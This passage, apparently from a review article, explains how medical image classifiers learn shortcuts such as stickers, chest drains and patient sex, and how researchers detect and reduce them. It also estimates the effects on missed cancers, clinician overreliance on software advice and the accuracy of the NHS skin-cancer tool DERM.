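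Each saliency map explains only one decision, so an expert has to look through many of them before drawing a conclusion about the network. Cooke and colleagues also note that some maps barely change when researchers replace the network's weights with random numbers. Those maps evidently reflect edges in the image more than anything the network has learned.

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* introduces OSCAR, a method that tries to turn heatmaps into a statistical test. It compares three networks: the suspect network, a reference network trained on data in which the marker and the disease are not linked, and a network trained to recognise the marker. For each network, the tester makes a heatmap of every test image, divides it into regions, ranks the regions by importance, and takes the median rank of each region over all the images.

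If the suspect network uses the marker, its ranking should resemble the marker network's. Some resemblance is innocent, because any network will look at the chest more than at the black border. OSCAR therefore subtracts from both rankings whatever the reference network's ranking can predict, and correlates what is left:

ρ = correlation(suspect ranks − prediction from reference, marker ranks − prediction from reference)

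For the networks trained on films that linked effusion to sex, this partial correlation was between 0.76 and 0.92. It fell towards zero as the researchers added more films that broke the link. The maps did not highlight any single area of the chest films, which fits a marker like sex that affects the whole image.

OSCAR addresses the objection that heatmaps are anecdotal, and it can detect a marker that people can't see. It doesn't fully solve the problem of overlap, because if the marker and the disease occupy the same regions, the reference network will also rank those regions highly. The subtraction may then remove the resemblance that would have revealed the shortcut.

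The method also needs labels for the marker, enough balanced data to train the reference network, and images that line up. Chest X-rays roughly line up, but photographs of moles have no common anatomy to align, and a sticker could be in a different region each time.

### Comparing images that share a diagnosis

Some features, such as a patient's age or the asymmetry of a mole, have no specific location in an image. Reimers and colleagues tested whether skin classifiers use such features by checking whether the classifier's score still varied with the feature among images with the same true diagnosis. If benign moles get systematically higher scores in older patients than in younger ones, the classifier is presumably responding to age or to something correlated with it.

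In the simplest version, the tester subtracts the average for each diagnosis from both the feature and the score, then calculates how much of the remaining variation in the scores a straight line can explain. The tester then shuffles the values 1,000 times to see what chance would produce, and counts the feature as used if the real figure is higher than 99% of the shuffled ones. The researchers also ran two more flexible tests that can detect curved relationships.

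They applied all three to classifiers based on two successful entries in ISIC competitions. The classifiers used a mole's asymmetry and border to recognise melanoma, as dermatologists do, but not its colour. They also used the patient's age, skin colour and the coloured patches.

Before that, Reimers and colleagues had checked the tests on four features that should carry little or no information, such as the angle of the lesion in the picture. By a count of their published results, 17 of 276 checks came out positive, when a 1% error rate would give about three. Nine of the 17 involved the image's identification number. Those nine may not be false positives. If the archive numbers images in the order they arrive, the number would help identify which collection an image came from, as the year did in G-AUDIT.

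The result for the patches is less conclusive than it looks because the patched moles are mostly children's and look harmless anyway. Even a classifier that ignored the patches would give these moles lower scores, and the test would wrongly show that it uses patches.

### A marker in the features is not yet a shortcut

Other tests check whether the marker can be identified from a network's internal features, but this doesn't show whether the network relies on it. In the effusion networks, a simple classifier could recognise the patient's sex with an AUC of 0.924 from the features of the network trained on lopsided data, and 0.909 from those of the network trained on balanced data. Yet the balanced network did far better in its worst group, which suggests that only the network trained on lopsided data relied heavily on sex.

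Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026), in *SHORTKIT-ML*, collected more than 20 detection methods, many of which examine features in this way, in one software package. They tested 12 of them on artificial data with no shortcut, and three gave a false alarm every time. Requiring at least seven of the 12 to agree removed these false alarms but missed weak shortcuts, since only five methods detected the weakest one in the tests.

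Six to eight of 13 methods flagged the patient's sex in features from CheXpert X-rays, or three to five of ten without the three unreliable methods. Within each network, the methods gave the same pattern of results for age as for race, which Cajas and colleagues take as a sign that yes-or-no thresholds hide real differences. Running many tests is sensible, but the number of positive results is hard to interpret when several tests measure the same thing. The X-ray experiments covered only sex, age and race, so it is unknown how well the package would detect a drain or a scanner.

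### Finding a marker that nobody has thought of

Most of these tests require researchers to name the marker first. G-AUDIT, the four-group count, CAPRA, OSCAR and the dependence tests all need at least some labels for it, and editing an image requires knowing what to draw.

A recorded attribute can sometimes reveal an unrecorded one that correlates with it. In ISIC, the patient's age and the source collection each predict the diagnosis, because all the SONIC moles belonged to children and were benign. Even without a column for stickers, auditing those attributes would probably have led to the SONIC photographs, and anyone who opened a few of them would have seen the stickers.

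Covering the diseased area is the best general test for a marker that nobody has identified, since it requires only knowing where the disease is. On the ISIC photographs, it would have shown that something outside the mole predicts the diagnosis. A developer could then look for the marker by covering the rest of the picture piece by piece, or by examining the benign images with the most confident scores, using heatmaps as a guide. Clustering might find the same group of photographs. Once the developer suspects the sticker, pasting it beside cancers gives an estimate of how many the network would miss.

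This sequence works less well for a scanner's signature. Covering the finding would still show that the model uses a shortcut, because the signature remains in the background, but a clinician could not identify the signature from the image or a heatmap. The developer would have to check the records of machines and sites, if the hospital kept them.

Covering part of the image would not reveal a shortcut based on a marker that exists only inside the lesion. The globular pigment of the SONIC children's moles may be such a marker. Exposing that shortcut would require melanomas that look like children's moles, and the archive may have few or none.

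## How shortcuts are reduced

Developers who know or suspect that a classifier relies on a marker can change the training images, add a penalty to the loss, remove the marker from the encoder's features, give more weight to cases in which the shortcut fails, or correct the scores after training. Most of these methods need labels for the marker. Many also need training images in which the marker appears with the opposite of its usual diagnosis, and the ISIC archive has no such images for its coloured patches.

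### Dropping, covering and rebalancing images

The simplest remedy is to drop every training image that contains the marker. When Rieger and colleagues did this with the ISIC patches, they discarded about half of the benign images, but the network was no worse at recognising cancers in photographs without patches.

But a network trained only on images without patches does not learn to ignore them. Retraining on images with the patches painted out, as Nauta and colleagues did, has the same weakness. When they pasted a patch beside cancers that their retrained network had caught, it missed 39% of them.

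Developers can instead keep every image and cover everything except the lesion. *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (Bissoto, Valle and Avila, 2020) replaced each background pixel with that pixel's average over the training set. This requires an outline of the lesion but no labels for markers, and it covers any marker outside the outline. The AUC fell from 0.863 to 0.815 on ISIC images and from 0.835 to 0.771 on the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, a teaching collection with many difficult cases.

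Part of the drop in score on ISIC may come from losing shortcuts that had inflated it. This explanation is less convincing for the Atlas, which comes from a different source and has no coloured patches. The skin around a lesion probably contains some real evidence, although the Atlas score could also have dropped because a program drew the outlines and mistakenly hid parts of the lesions. Covering the background also doesn't remove hair, gel bubbles or ink on the lesion itself.

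Rebalancing leaves the images intact and changes how often the network sees each kind of case. Müller and Berens tested it on chest films in which the patient's sex correctly indicated whether there was fluid around the lung 95% of the time. They repeated films with the rare combinations of sex and fluid until all four combinations were equally common, so the network saw each of these films about 19 times as often as each of the others. In the earlier odds calculation, this sets the marker's likelihood ratio to 1, so using the marker no longer lowers the loss.

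The AUC rose from 0.46 to 0.84 on a test set with the link reversed, and from 0.79 to 0.88 on the collection's ordinary test set. Training also took less time. The method is simple, but it requires a marker label for every training image and enough misaligned cases to keep the network from memorising the repeated ones.

### A penalty on the patch's influence

Rieger and colleagues also added a term to the loss that penalises the network for relying on the patch:

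total loss = cross-entropy + λ × Σ |β(patch) − 0|

Here β(patch) is the patch's contribution to the network's output, and the sum is over the training images that have a patch. The zero is the contribution the developers want, and λ sets the penalty's weight relative to ordinary diagnostic errors.

To calculate β, they used contextual decomposition, which splits the signal in each layer into a part from the chosen pixels and a part from everything else, and carries both forward to the output. This needs little extra memory and works when the early layers are frozen. Developers must know where the patch is in each training image, so they could not use the method in this form against a scanner's signature, which is spread over the whole image and cannot be outlined separately from the anatomy.

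| Training method | AUC, images without patches | AUC, all images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, all images | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Ordinary, patched images dropped | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Penalty on the patches | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Older penalty, based on gradients | 0.75 | 0.86 |

The penalty did 0.01 better than dropping the patched images, and results varied by up to 0.006 between training runs. The older method, which penalises the output's sensitivity to each pixel in the patch, did much worse. However, it needed so much memory that the researchers had to train it in small batches, which may have hurt its results.

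Rieger and colleagues did not measure how many cancers the network missed when there was a patch beside the lesion. Neither test set contains such a cancer, and they did not paste patches into malignant images. Their heatmaps show that the network gave the patches less weight after training, which is encouraging. But the penalty acted only on patches beside benign moles, and a network can combine evidence differently when the lesion looks malignant. The small gain in AUC therefore doesn't show whether the method prevents the false negatives that make the patches dangerous.

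### Unlearning the marker

Other methods try to remove the marker from the encoder's features. In one common design, a second classification head learns to detect the marker from the same features the main head uses for diagnosis. Training improves the second head as usual but reverses the sign of its corrections before applying them to the encoder. The encoder therefore changes to make the marker harder to detect, while the main head's corrections keep the features useful for diagnosis.

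Bissoto and colleagues tried this in 2020 with a method called Learning Not to Learn. They labelled seven artefacts by hand in 2,594 ISIC images, including rulers, ink, dark corners and patches, and gave each artefact its own head in the network. They then built "trap sets", in which the correlation between artefacts and malignancy in the training images was reversed in the test images.

On the trap test, a network with ordinary training had an AUC of 0.447. Unlearning raised it to 0.514, which is still close to guessing, while covering the background raised it to 0.624. On outside images, unlearning raised the AUC from 0.722 to 0.760 for the Atlas's dermoscopic photographs and from 0.658 to 0.682 for its ordinary close-ups. The researchers concluded that existing methods were not ready for skin lesions. They found only modest links between the seven artefacts and the diagnosis in the original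 data, and suspected that the more harmful markers were subtle differences in equipment, which nobody could label by eye.

*Skin Deep Unlearning* disputes this conclusion. With seven heads working at once, some may have interfered with others, and the earlier experiment did not test them one at a time. The newer experiments targeted ink and rulers separately. For ink, the researchers removed every benign lesion with markings from the training set and duplicated the marked melanomas, so ink always meant melanoma. They then tested the networks on the 130 Heidelberg lesions, photographed with and without ink. (They added the rulers digitally.)

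| Marker | Method | AUC without the marker | AUC with the marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ink | Ordinary training | 0.990 | 0.902 |
| Ink | Best unlearning method | 0.991 | 0.957 |
| Rulers | Ordinary training | 0.999 | 0.831 |
| Rulers | Best unlearning method | 0.999 | 0.958 |

Unlearning recovered more than half of the AUC lost to ink and about three-quarters of the AUC lost to rulers, without reducing performance on unmarked images. A different method worked best for each marker, so a developer would have to try several. However, the AUCs for ink and rulers were each measured only on images with that marker, so they would not change if the marker raised all the scores by the same amount.

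The researchers also tried to make the networks unlearn which camera took each image, using the original image size as a stand-in for the camera. The results depended heavily on the network. On one outside dataset, the method raised one network's AUC from 0.768 to 0.857 and lowered another's from 0.704 to 0.617.

### Separating the marker from the disease

Disentanglement keeps the marker in the features but confines it to its own part of them. The encoder's output has two halves. One predicts the disease, the other predicts the marker, and training penalises any statistical dependence between them:

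loss = average classification loss + λ × D(disease features, marker features)

The methods differ in how they measure the dependence D. Distance correlation compares the distances between images in a batch in one half with those in the other, and it is zero only if the halves are independent. Mutual information measures how much one half reveals about the other, and an additional small network has to estimate it during training. Müller and Berens compared both measures with gradient reversal, rebalancing and a third dependence measure. The table gives their main results for detecting fluid around the lung, with sex as the marker.

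| Method | AUC, ordinary test set | AUC, link reversed | Training time, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.79 | 0.46 | 6 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 2 |
| Gradient reversal | 0.83 | 0.64 | 19 |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 14 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 3 |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52 |

The distance correlation penalty had almost no effect on its own, probably because sex and disease status were aligned in 95% of the training films. Even features that described the lungs perfectly would have been strongly correlated with sex, so the penalty would have discouraged them. Rebalancing the training data removes that conflict. The mutual information method worked without rebalancing but took many times longer.

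Disentanglement added almost nothing to rebalancing on these films, but it helped more on retinal scans with an artificial noise pattern as the marker. When the link between marker and disease was reversed, rebalancing alone had an AUC of 0.90, and adding distance correlation raised it to 0.98. This also left much less information about the marker in the disease features, although a marker can be present in the features without affecting the diagnosis. On the retinal scans, the methods clearly improved on ordinary training only once marker and disease agreed in about 90% of cases.

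These experiments each had one known marker. In *MIMM-X*, Fay, Reguigui and colleagues (2025) trained networks to tell younger from older people on brain scans in which age was linked to both sex and the study that supplied the scan. When both links were reversed, ordinarily trained networks were right 27% of the time. An earlier mutual information method that removed only one marker reached 46%, still worse than guessing. Removing both raised accuracy to 83%. Removing the obvious marker may therefore help little if a second one remains, as could happen with SONIC's stickers and camera.

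Rebalancing for both markers reached 82%, nearly the same. Fay and colleagues point out that rebalancing enlarged the training set by 224%. The extra images are repeats, though, so it requires more computing time but no new patients. Fay and colleagues' own method still requires developers to name the markers in advance.

Clinicians can often name the shortcut. In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model*, Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues (2026) used a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs its own programs, to build a detector for collapsed lungs. When the agent used clinicians' knowledge about chest drains, a measure of the detector's reliance on drains fell from 0.53 to 0.07, and the AUC on films without drains improved in every patient group tested. The share of false alarms that came from films with drains fell from 40% to 19%, close to the 16% expected if drains played no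 part.

At its default threshold, the resulting model still detected only 68% of the collapsed lungs without a drain, with a specificity of 85%. A model that relies less on the drain may still miss a small collapse.

### Copying a teacher that never saw the marker

Distillation trains one network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, the teacher learned from a small set of images without the marker, and the student from a larger set in which the marker was linked to the disease. Simple classifiers attached to several layers of each network produced a diagnosis at each depth. The student's loss was

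loss = cross-entropy + Σ (difference between the student's and teacher's probabilities at each layer)

The second term rises if the marker makes the student more confident than the teacher. It acts on both early and late layers, so it can counter shortcuts based on faint noise as well as visible objects.

The method needs no marker labels for the student's images, but it does need clean images to train the teacher. The researchers used 20% of the images for this, or about 220 photographs of skin lesions and 580 chest films. They could easily be sure that these images were clean because they had added the markers themselves, but this would be difficult with a scanner's signature that nobody can see. Developers facing a real shortcut may also lack images in which the marker is equally common in both classes. The researchers used such images to decide when to stop training in the skin and chest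 experiments.

### GroupDRO, JTT and DFR

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or GroupDRO, divides the training images into groups by diagnosis and marker. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images, so a small group has little influence. GroupDRO minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

objective = the smallest possible value of (the largest average loss in any group)

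If untreated collapsed lungs have the highest loss, the next updates concentrate on them, however few there are. The method requires a marker label for every training image and some images in each group it is meant to protect. A very small group can be a problem because the network may memorise it.

Just Train Twice (JTT) does not need training images labeled for the shortcut. Developers first train an ordinary network and collect the training images it gets wrong, on the assumption that the shortcut fails on many of them. They then train a second network in which those images count several times. However, the first network may also get an image wrong because the image is mislabeled or shows an unusually difficult lesion, and JTT gives extra weight to those images as well.

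*Preventing Shortcut Learning* compared both methods with distillation on skin images. The marker, either a small square or faint noise, coincided with the malignant class in 95% or 100% of the training images. The table shows the gap in sensitivity between cancers with the marker and cancers without it. A gap of 1 means the network detected every cancer with the marker and none without it.

| Method | Square, 95% | Noise, 95% | Square, 100% | Noise, 100% |
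|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| GroupDRO | 0.80 | 0.97 | – | – |
| JTT | 0.79 | 0.95 | – | – |
| CutMix | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| Distillation | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

(The square was always in the same place. CutMix is a general training technique that replaces part of one image with a piece of another.)

GroupDRO and JTT barely helped at 95% but did better with weaker links. At 75%, they cut the gap for the square from 0.27 to about 0.2. The researchers used recommended settings without tuning them for these images, so careful tuning might improve the results. The distillation figures are impressive. A small gap alone would not show that a method works, since a network that missed every cancer would have no gap, but the researchers report that distillation also had the best overall AUC on test images with the marker equally common in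 both classes.

Deep Feature Reweighting, or DFR, keeps the encoder unchanged after ordinary training and retrains only the last layer of the classification head, using a small separate set of images in which every combination of marker and diagnosis is equally common. The idea is that the encoder has learned features of both the disease and the marker, but the last layer gives the marker too much weight. Only the small set needs marker labels, and retraining one layer is quick. Kina and Petersen tried DFR on films of collapsed lungs, with chest drains as the marker. The AUC on misaligned cases rose from 0.23 to 0.45, which is still slightly worse than chance, and the AUC on aligned cases fell from 0.995 to 0.81.

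### Recalibrating each marker group

Kina and Petersen propose correcting the scores themselves. Because ordinary training ties each marker group's scores to that group's share of disease, the correction moves all groups to one shared prevalence. If r is the score, π_g the prevalence in the image's marker group and π* the shared prevalence, the corrected score is

r(π*/π_g) ÷ [r(π*/π_g) + (1 − r)(1 − π*)/(1 − π_g)]

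This is the earlier odds calculation run backwards:

corrected odds = original odds × (shared odds of disease ÷ the group's odds of disease)

In the training data, 75% of the films with a collapsed lung had a drain, compared with 25% of the other films. If the two diagnoses were equally common, the odds of disease would be 3 with a drain and 1/3 without. For example, a film with a drain might score 0.70 and a film without one 0.40. Adjusting both to a shared prevalence of 50% lowers the first score to 0.44 and raises the second to 0.67, so the untreated patient now ranks above the one with the drain.

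They fitted a flexible correction curve to each group on the validation films, weighted so that diseased and healthy films counted equally. For the DenseNet network, the AUC rose from 0.23 to 0.73 on misaligned cases and fell from 0.995 to 0.73 on aligned cases. The earlier 0.995 had depended largely on the drains. The fall would be a real loss in a hospital where drains and collapsed lungs still went together, but mainly for patients who had already been treated.

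If the network's scores from the lungs alone follow bell-shaped curves with an AUC of 0.73, an ideal classifier that gave the drain its proper weight would have an AUC of about 0.99 on aligned cases and 0.12 on misaligned ones. The network's AUC of 0.23 on misaligned cases is above that 0.12, so it relied on the drain no more than its training data justified, even though 0.23 may look like a serious failure. This fits the view of shortcuts as a problem of calibration.

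The evidence is limited because the test set had only 100 films, about 25 for each combination of drain and diagnosis. With so few, the 95% confidence interval for an AUC of 0.73 runs from roughly 0.59 to 0.87. The rise from 0.23 is too large to be chance, but small differences between methods could be due to chance. The ranges that Kina and Petersen report show the variation between ten training runs, not the uncertainty from having so few patients.

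The drain labels are a second weakness, because they came from a network with an AUC of 0.84 on a test of 60 films. To limit mistakes, the researchers kept only films with scores in roughly the top or bottom tenth, so the experiment left out most of the films on which the drain was hard to judge. Recalibration also gave the best result in a second collection, where the drain labels came from an earlier study.

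Because each group has its own curve, a person or a program must decide whether a drain is present before the patient gets a score. Stickers are easy to see and the scanner used is usually recorded, but drains can be hard to distinguish from other tubes. A hospital could not discard the doubtful films. In the example above, wrongly recording a drain on an untreated patient's film would divide the odds of disease by 3 instead of multiplying them by 3, leaving them at a ninth of the correct value.

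Kina and Petersen also describe a training penalty that avoids this requirement. It compares the average score of diseased films with and without the marker, does the same for healthy films, and penalises the differences. The marker labels are then needed only during training.

### Why a frozen foundation model does not solve the problem

Many developers now use a foundation model, a large encoder that others have trained on a broad collection of images, instead of training an encoder for each task. They keep it frozen and train only a small classification head on its features. The biased labels therefore don't affect the encoder, which might seem to prevent it from learning the shortcut.

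But a good general encoder represents everything visible in the film, including the drain. If drains and collapsed lungs occur together in the head's training data, giving weight to the drain's features lowers the loss, as it would in any other network. Freezing the encoder also rules out unlearning, disentanglement and other methods that change its features.

Kina and Petersen tested two medical foundation models whose documented training data did not include the experiment's films. Each cell gives the AUC on aligned cases, then on misaligned cases.

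| Encoder | Ordinary head | DFR | Recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, trained on the task | 0.995, 0.23 | 0.81, 0.45 | 0.73, 0.73 |
| MedSigLIP, frozen | 0.89, 0.57 | 0.73, 0.63 | 0.76, 0.87 |
| MedImageInsight, frozen | 0.90, 0.64 | 0.75, 0.69 | 0.73, 0.89 |

The frozen encoders did much better than DenseNet on misaligned cases, perhaps because they represented the lungs better or because training could not adapt them to drains. Their performance was still 0.26 to 0.32 lower on misaligned cases than on aligned ones. This agrees with Xiang and colleagues' results for pasted stickers, which also came from a frozen general encoder.

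After recalibration, both frozen models did better on misaligned cases than on aligned ones. If the drain no longer influenced them, the two figures should be about equal. Recalibration may have overcorrected, leading the models to treat a drain as evidence against a collapsed lung, although the small test set could also have contained unusually clear untreated cases. The training penalty gave MedImageInsight similar figures of 0.77 and 0.89, the best combined result of any method on these films.

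### When no cancer has the marker

Several of these methods cannot help with the coloured patches in ISIC because the dataset has no images of melanomas with a patch. Rebalancing has no such images to repeat, GroupDRO cannot calculate a loss for that group, and DFR cannot build its balanced set. JTT can run, but the errors it collects will include no melanoma beside a patch, so the second network, like the first, has no examples from which to learn to recognise one.

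Recalibration fails because the prevalence among patched images is zero, and the formula divides by it. Adding half a count, as before, would avoid dividing by zero but would multiply the odds by more than 4,000, turning a harmless mole's score of 0.01 into 0.98. This overcorrects because real networks lower the score much less than the ideal calculation predicts. The training penalty on average scores can still compare benign images with and without patches, but the half meant to protect cancers can't make that comparison because no cancer images have patches.

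Dropping the patched images, covering the background, penalising the patch's influence, unlearning and distillation all remain possible. The best direct evidence for unlearning is the ink experiment, which had the same structure in reverse because no benign training image had ink. Unlearning recovered part of the loss. The evidence for distillation is in the 100% columns of the table of sensitivity gaps, where the gap stayed below 0.1 even though no training image broke the link. A sticker might be harder to handle than a small artificial square. A teacher trained without patches could still be biased towards "benign" when an image contains one, as Nauta and colleagues' retrained network was, and the student would copy the mistake.

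Developers can also create the missing cases by pasting patches into some of the malignant training images. CutMix does something like this by accident, since it can move a piece of an image containing the marker into an image from the other class. It cut the gap for the square by more than half, even when the link between marker and class was perfect, but did not reduce the gap for noise. Pewton and colleagues' results with artificial dark corners also suggest that adding a marker to training images can help. The patches should go into benign images as well, or the network may learn that traces of pasting indicate cancer.

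Pasted images would make rebalancing, GroupDRO, DFR and recalibration possible again, and would give developers some way to choose settings such as λ. Developers would still need real photographs of melanomas beside stickers to check the result. A clinic could take these cheaply by photographing each suspicious lesion with and without a sticker beside it before biopsy.

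## What the errors mean for patients and clinics

Nauta and colleagues' sticker results give a rough idea of how many patients a clinic would misdiagnose with such a classifier. Suppose a clinic photographs 1,000 lesions, 50 of them malignant, and the staff put a sticker beside 30% for reasons unrelated to the diagnosis. About 15 cancers and 285 benign lesions then have a sticker. The table uses the original network's measured sensitivity and specificity (88.6% and 53.7% without a sticker, 19.1% and 99.9% with one).

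| | Same clinic, no stickers (1,000 lesions) | Lesions without a sticker (700) | Lesions with a sticker (300) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers | 50 | 35 | 15 |
| Cancers called benign | 6 | 4 | 12 |
| Benign lesions called malignant | 440 | 308 | 0 |
| Share of all lesions called benign | 52% | 52% | 99% |
| Negative predictive value | 98.9% | 98.9% | 95.9% |

The stickers raise the number of missed cancers from about 6 to about 16. In the sticker group, about 96% of the lesions called benign really are benign (the negative predictive value). That figure could reassure a patient more than it should, because 285 of the 300 lesions are benign and a program that called every lesion benign would be right 95% of the time. The classifier is only slightly better because it flags about 3 of the 300.

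Even this small advantage may not be real, because the specificity of 99.9% comes from children's moles, which are easy to classify. A test gives no information when its sensitivity and specificity add up to 100%, so this one would be useless if it cleared 81% of ordinary moles photographed with a sticker.

False alarms fall from 440 to 308, so accuracy rises from 55% to 68% even though the number of missed cancers nearly triples. If the clinic tracked only accuracy or workload, it would think the software had improved when the stickers arrived.

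Nauta and colleagues' retrained network would miss about 13 cancers in the same clinic, or 8 if nobody used stickers. Banning stickers would reduce the number of missed cancers more than retraining did.

### What each error costs

The harm from a missed melanoma depends on whether it spreads before someone finds it. *A Reproducible and Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Dermoscopic Image Analysis* cites a five-year relative survival above 99% for melanoma that has not spread and 35.6% for melanoma that has reached distant parts of the body. Relative survival compares patients with similar people who do not have the disease. The difference between these figures shows the worst case for a delay, since many missed melanomas will still not have spread when a doctor finds them.

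A false alarm is much less serious than a missed cancer. It may only lead a dermatologist to look at the photograph, or it may lead to a biopsy, a scar and some anxious weeks. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service (NHS) in England on which treatments and technologies to use. Its *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) puts the price of a remote review by NHS staff at £8.20. The stickers prevented 132 false alarms, which at that price would save about £1,080 in reviews, but they also led to ten more missed cancers. The saving would be larger if many of those reviews would have led to appointments and biopsies, but few clinics would accept the additional missed cancers in exchange.

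The threshold should reflect how much worse a missed cancer is than a false alarm. If a classifier's probabilities are accurate, a threshold of 0.4 makes sense only when a missed cancer is 1.5 times as bad (0.6 divided by 0.4). A clinic that considered it 19 times as bad would use 0.05.

A tension pneumothorax can endanger a patient within minutes or hours. A false alarm usually takes a few minutes of a radiologist's time, as long as someone checks the film before putting in a drain.

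Researchers know less about how the errors affect patients than about how often they occur. An evaluation of one skin cancer system by NIHR ARC KSS, a health research collaboration in Kent, Surrey and Sussex, found limited data on anxiety and on the effects of missed cancers.

### How the software's role changes the harm

The same wrong "benign" can be harmless or fatal, depending on what happens next.

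If the software is a second reader, a doctor still examines every image. A miss by the software then leaves the patient no worse off than without it, unless the doctor relies on the software and looks less carefully.

If the software reorders a queue, a doctor still reads every film, but a patient whose condition the software misses may wait longer. Suppose 40 chest films are waiting and the software moves ten to the front because they show a drain. At two minutes a film, a patient with an unnoticed collapsed lung could wait up to 20 minutes longer than without the software. A delay that short matters little for most findings but could matter a great deal for a tension pneumothorax.

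If the software discharges patients, no one else reads their images, so every cancer it rules out that a specialist would have caught is an additional miss. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* counts these misses in a study of screening mammograms. The software ruled out 223 cancers, 82 of which radiologists had also missed. The other 141 are additional misses, about one for every 600 mammograms ruled out. Radiologists with fewer images to read might offset some of them by finding a few of the 66 cancers that they had missed but the software had not ruled out.

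A shortcut makes the software compare less favorably with doctors. Both often miss the same subtle cancers, but a sticker in the image would not mislead a dermatologist. A specialist would therefore have caught most of the cancers that the software misses because of stickers.

### Whether clinicians catch a wrong answer

Having a doctor check the software's answer is a safeguard only if the doctor notices errors, and one experiment suggests that doctors often miss them. In the experiment, described in the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion, and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

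| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly, suggestion right | Rated correctly, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures probably overstate the problem in practice. The researchers invented the suggestions, and users would soon stop trusting a product that was wrong on 30% of images. But they might become less watchful with a more accurate product.

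Other recent experiments found smaller effects. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 study of people reading radiographs, accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points after correct feedback and fell by 4.8 points after incorrect feedback, or by 9.6 points among students. The feedback included heatmaps, which evidently did not prevent the drop in accuracy.

In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), professionals did a dermatology task with advice from software. On the cases chosen for misleading advice, their accuracy fell from 51.0% before they saw the advice to 43.9% afterwards. When their first answer was right, they kept it about 85% of the time. But when they were wrong and the software was right, they switched only about 10% of the time. They resisted bad advice partly because they seldom took any advice, which would also limit the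 benefit of good software.

A doctor can also read an image correctly and still follow the software when deciding what to do next. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which trainee radiologists saw wrong risk estimates for breast images. In 19.4% of the cases where they chose the correct BI-RADS category, they still changed the patient's management to fit the wrong estimate. A test that only checks doctors' diagnoses would miss these errors.

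In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision after a wrong first reading when that reading came from software rather than a person. This is also encouraging, but the software had the same sensitivity as the human readers and lower specificity, so its additional mistakes were false alarms. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether people would catch a wrong "benign" reading.

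None of these experiments used errors caused by a shortcut. A dermatologist who knew about the sticker problem could distrust "benign" results for photographs with stickers, but clinicians could not take the same precaution with a scanner's signature that nobody can see.

### DERM in the NHS

DERM, made by the British company Skin Analytics, is the clearest example of skin cancer software used to discharge patients. NHS staff photograph a lesion with a smartphone and a dermoscopic lens, and DERM gives it one of several diagnoses. If the result is benign, the patient can leave the urgent cancer pathway without a specialist seeing the photograph. If the result is cancer or pre-cancer, a dermatologist reviews the case remotely.

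About 6% of urgent skin cancer referrals in the UK turn out to be cancer, according to NICE, so the prevalence is close to the 5% in the clinic example. NICE also reports DERM's accuracy in several studies:

| Study | Sensitivity, DERM | Sensitivity, dermatologists | Specificity, DERM | Specificity, dermatologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DERM-005 (dermatologists judging photographs) | 94.0% | 97.0% | 73.3% | 71.9% |
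| DERM-003 (dermatologists seeing patients) | 96.0% | 93.8% | 45.0% | 77.4% |

The differences in sensitivity could be due to chance. NICE found no evidence that DERM was less sensitive than dermatologists, but neither study was designed to show that the two were equivalent. In *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics*, Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues (2026) found that AI and dermatologists performed comparably across 11 studies, but judged that the way the studies chose patients and ran the AI carried a high risk of bias.

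The company's own figures are more recent. Skin Analytics' *Over 230,000 patients assessed across the UK* gives a sensitivity of 97% for 1,889 melanomas between December 2023 and November 2025, and a negative predictive value of 99.9% for melanoma. The second figure is higher but less informative. If both figures cover the same lesions, at most about 2% were melanomas, so calling every lesion benign would have given a negative predictive value of at least 98%.

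The sensitivity is more useful, because it suggests that any common marker is unlikely to cause a shortcut as damaging as the one from the ISIC patches. Suppose that DERM caught 98% of melanomas in ordinary photographs and 19% in photographs with some marker. Its overall sensitivity would be 97% if the marker appeared in a little over 1% of melanoma photographs, and lower if the marker were more common. A rare marker could still have this effect, and neither the company's summary nor NICE's guidance gives separate results for photographs with ink, rulers or stickers.

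These sensitivities also depend on finding the cancers that DERM missed. NICE notes that of 85,955 lesions in an earlier set of company data, only 27,747 had been assessed by a recent version of DERM and had a final outcome suitable for calculating sensitivity. If a discharged patient's melanoma never reaches the records, the calculated sensitivity will be too high.

A second reader can reduce the risk. NICE's assessors estimated that professional review would raise sensitivity from 95% to about 98%, catching three in five of the cancers that DERM missed. At two NHS trusts, second readers overturned 40% to 50% of DERM's proposed discharges. Nearly all of those lesions must have been benign, since very few of the lesions that DERM clears are cancers. Overturning half of the discharges at random would catch half of the missed cancers, so three in five is only slightly better. The estimate and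 the overturn rates come from different data, but together they suggest that much of the protection comes from readers' caution rather than from recognising the cancers.

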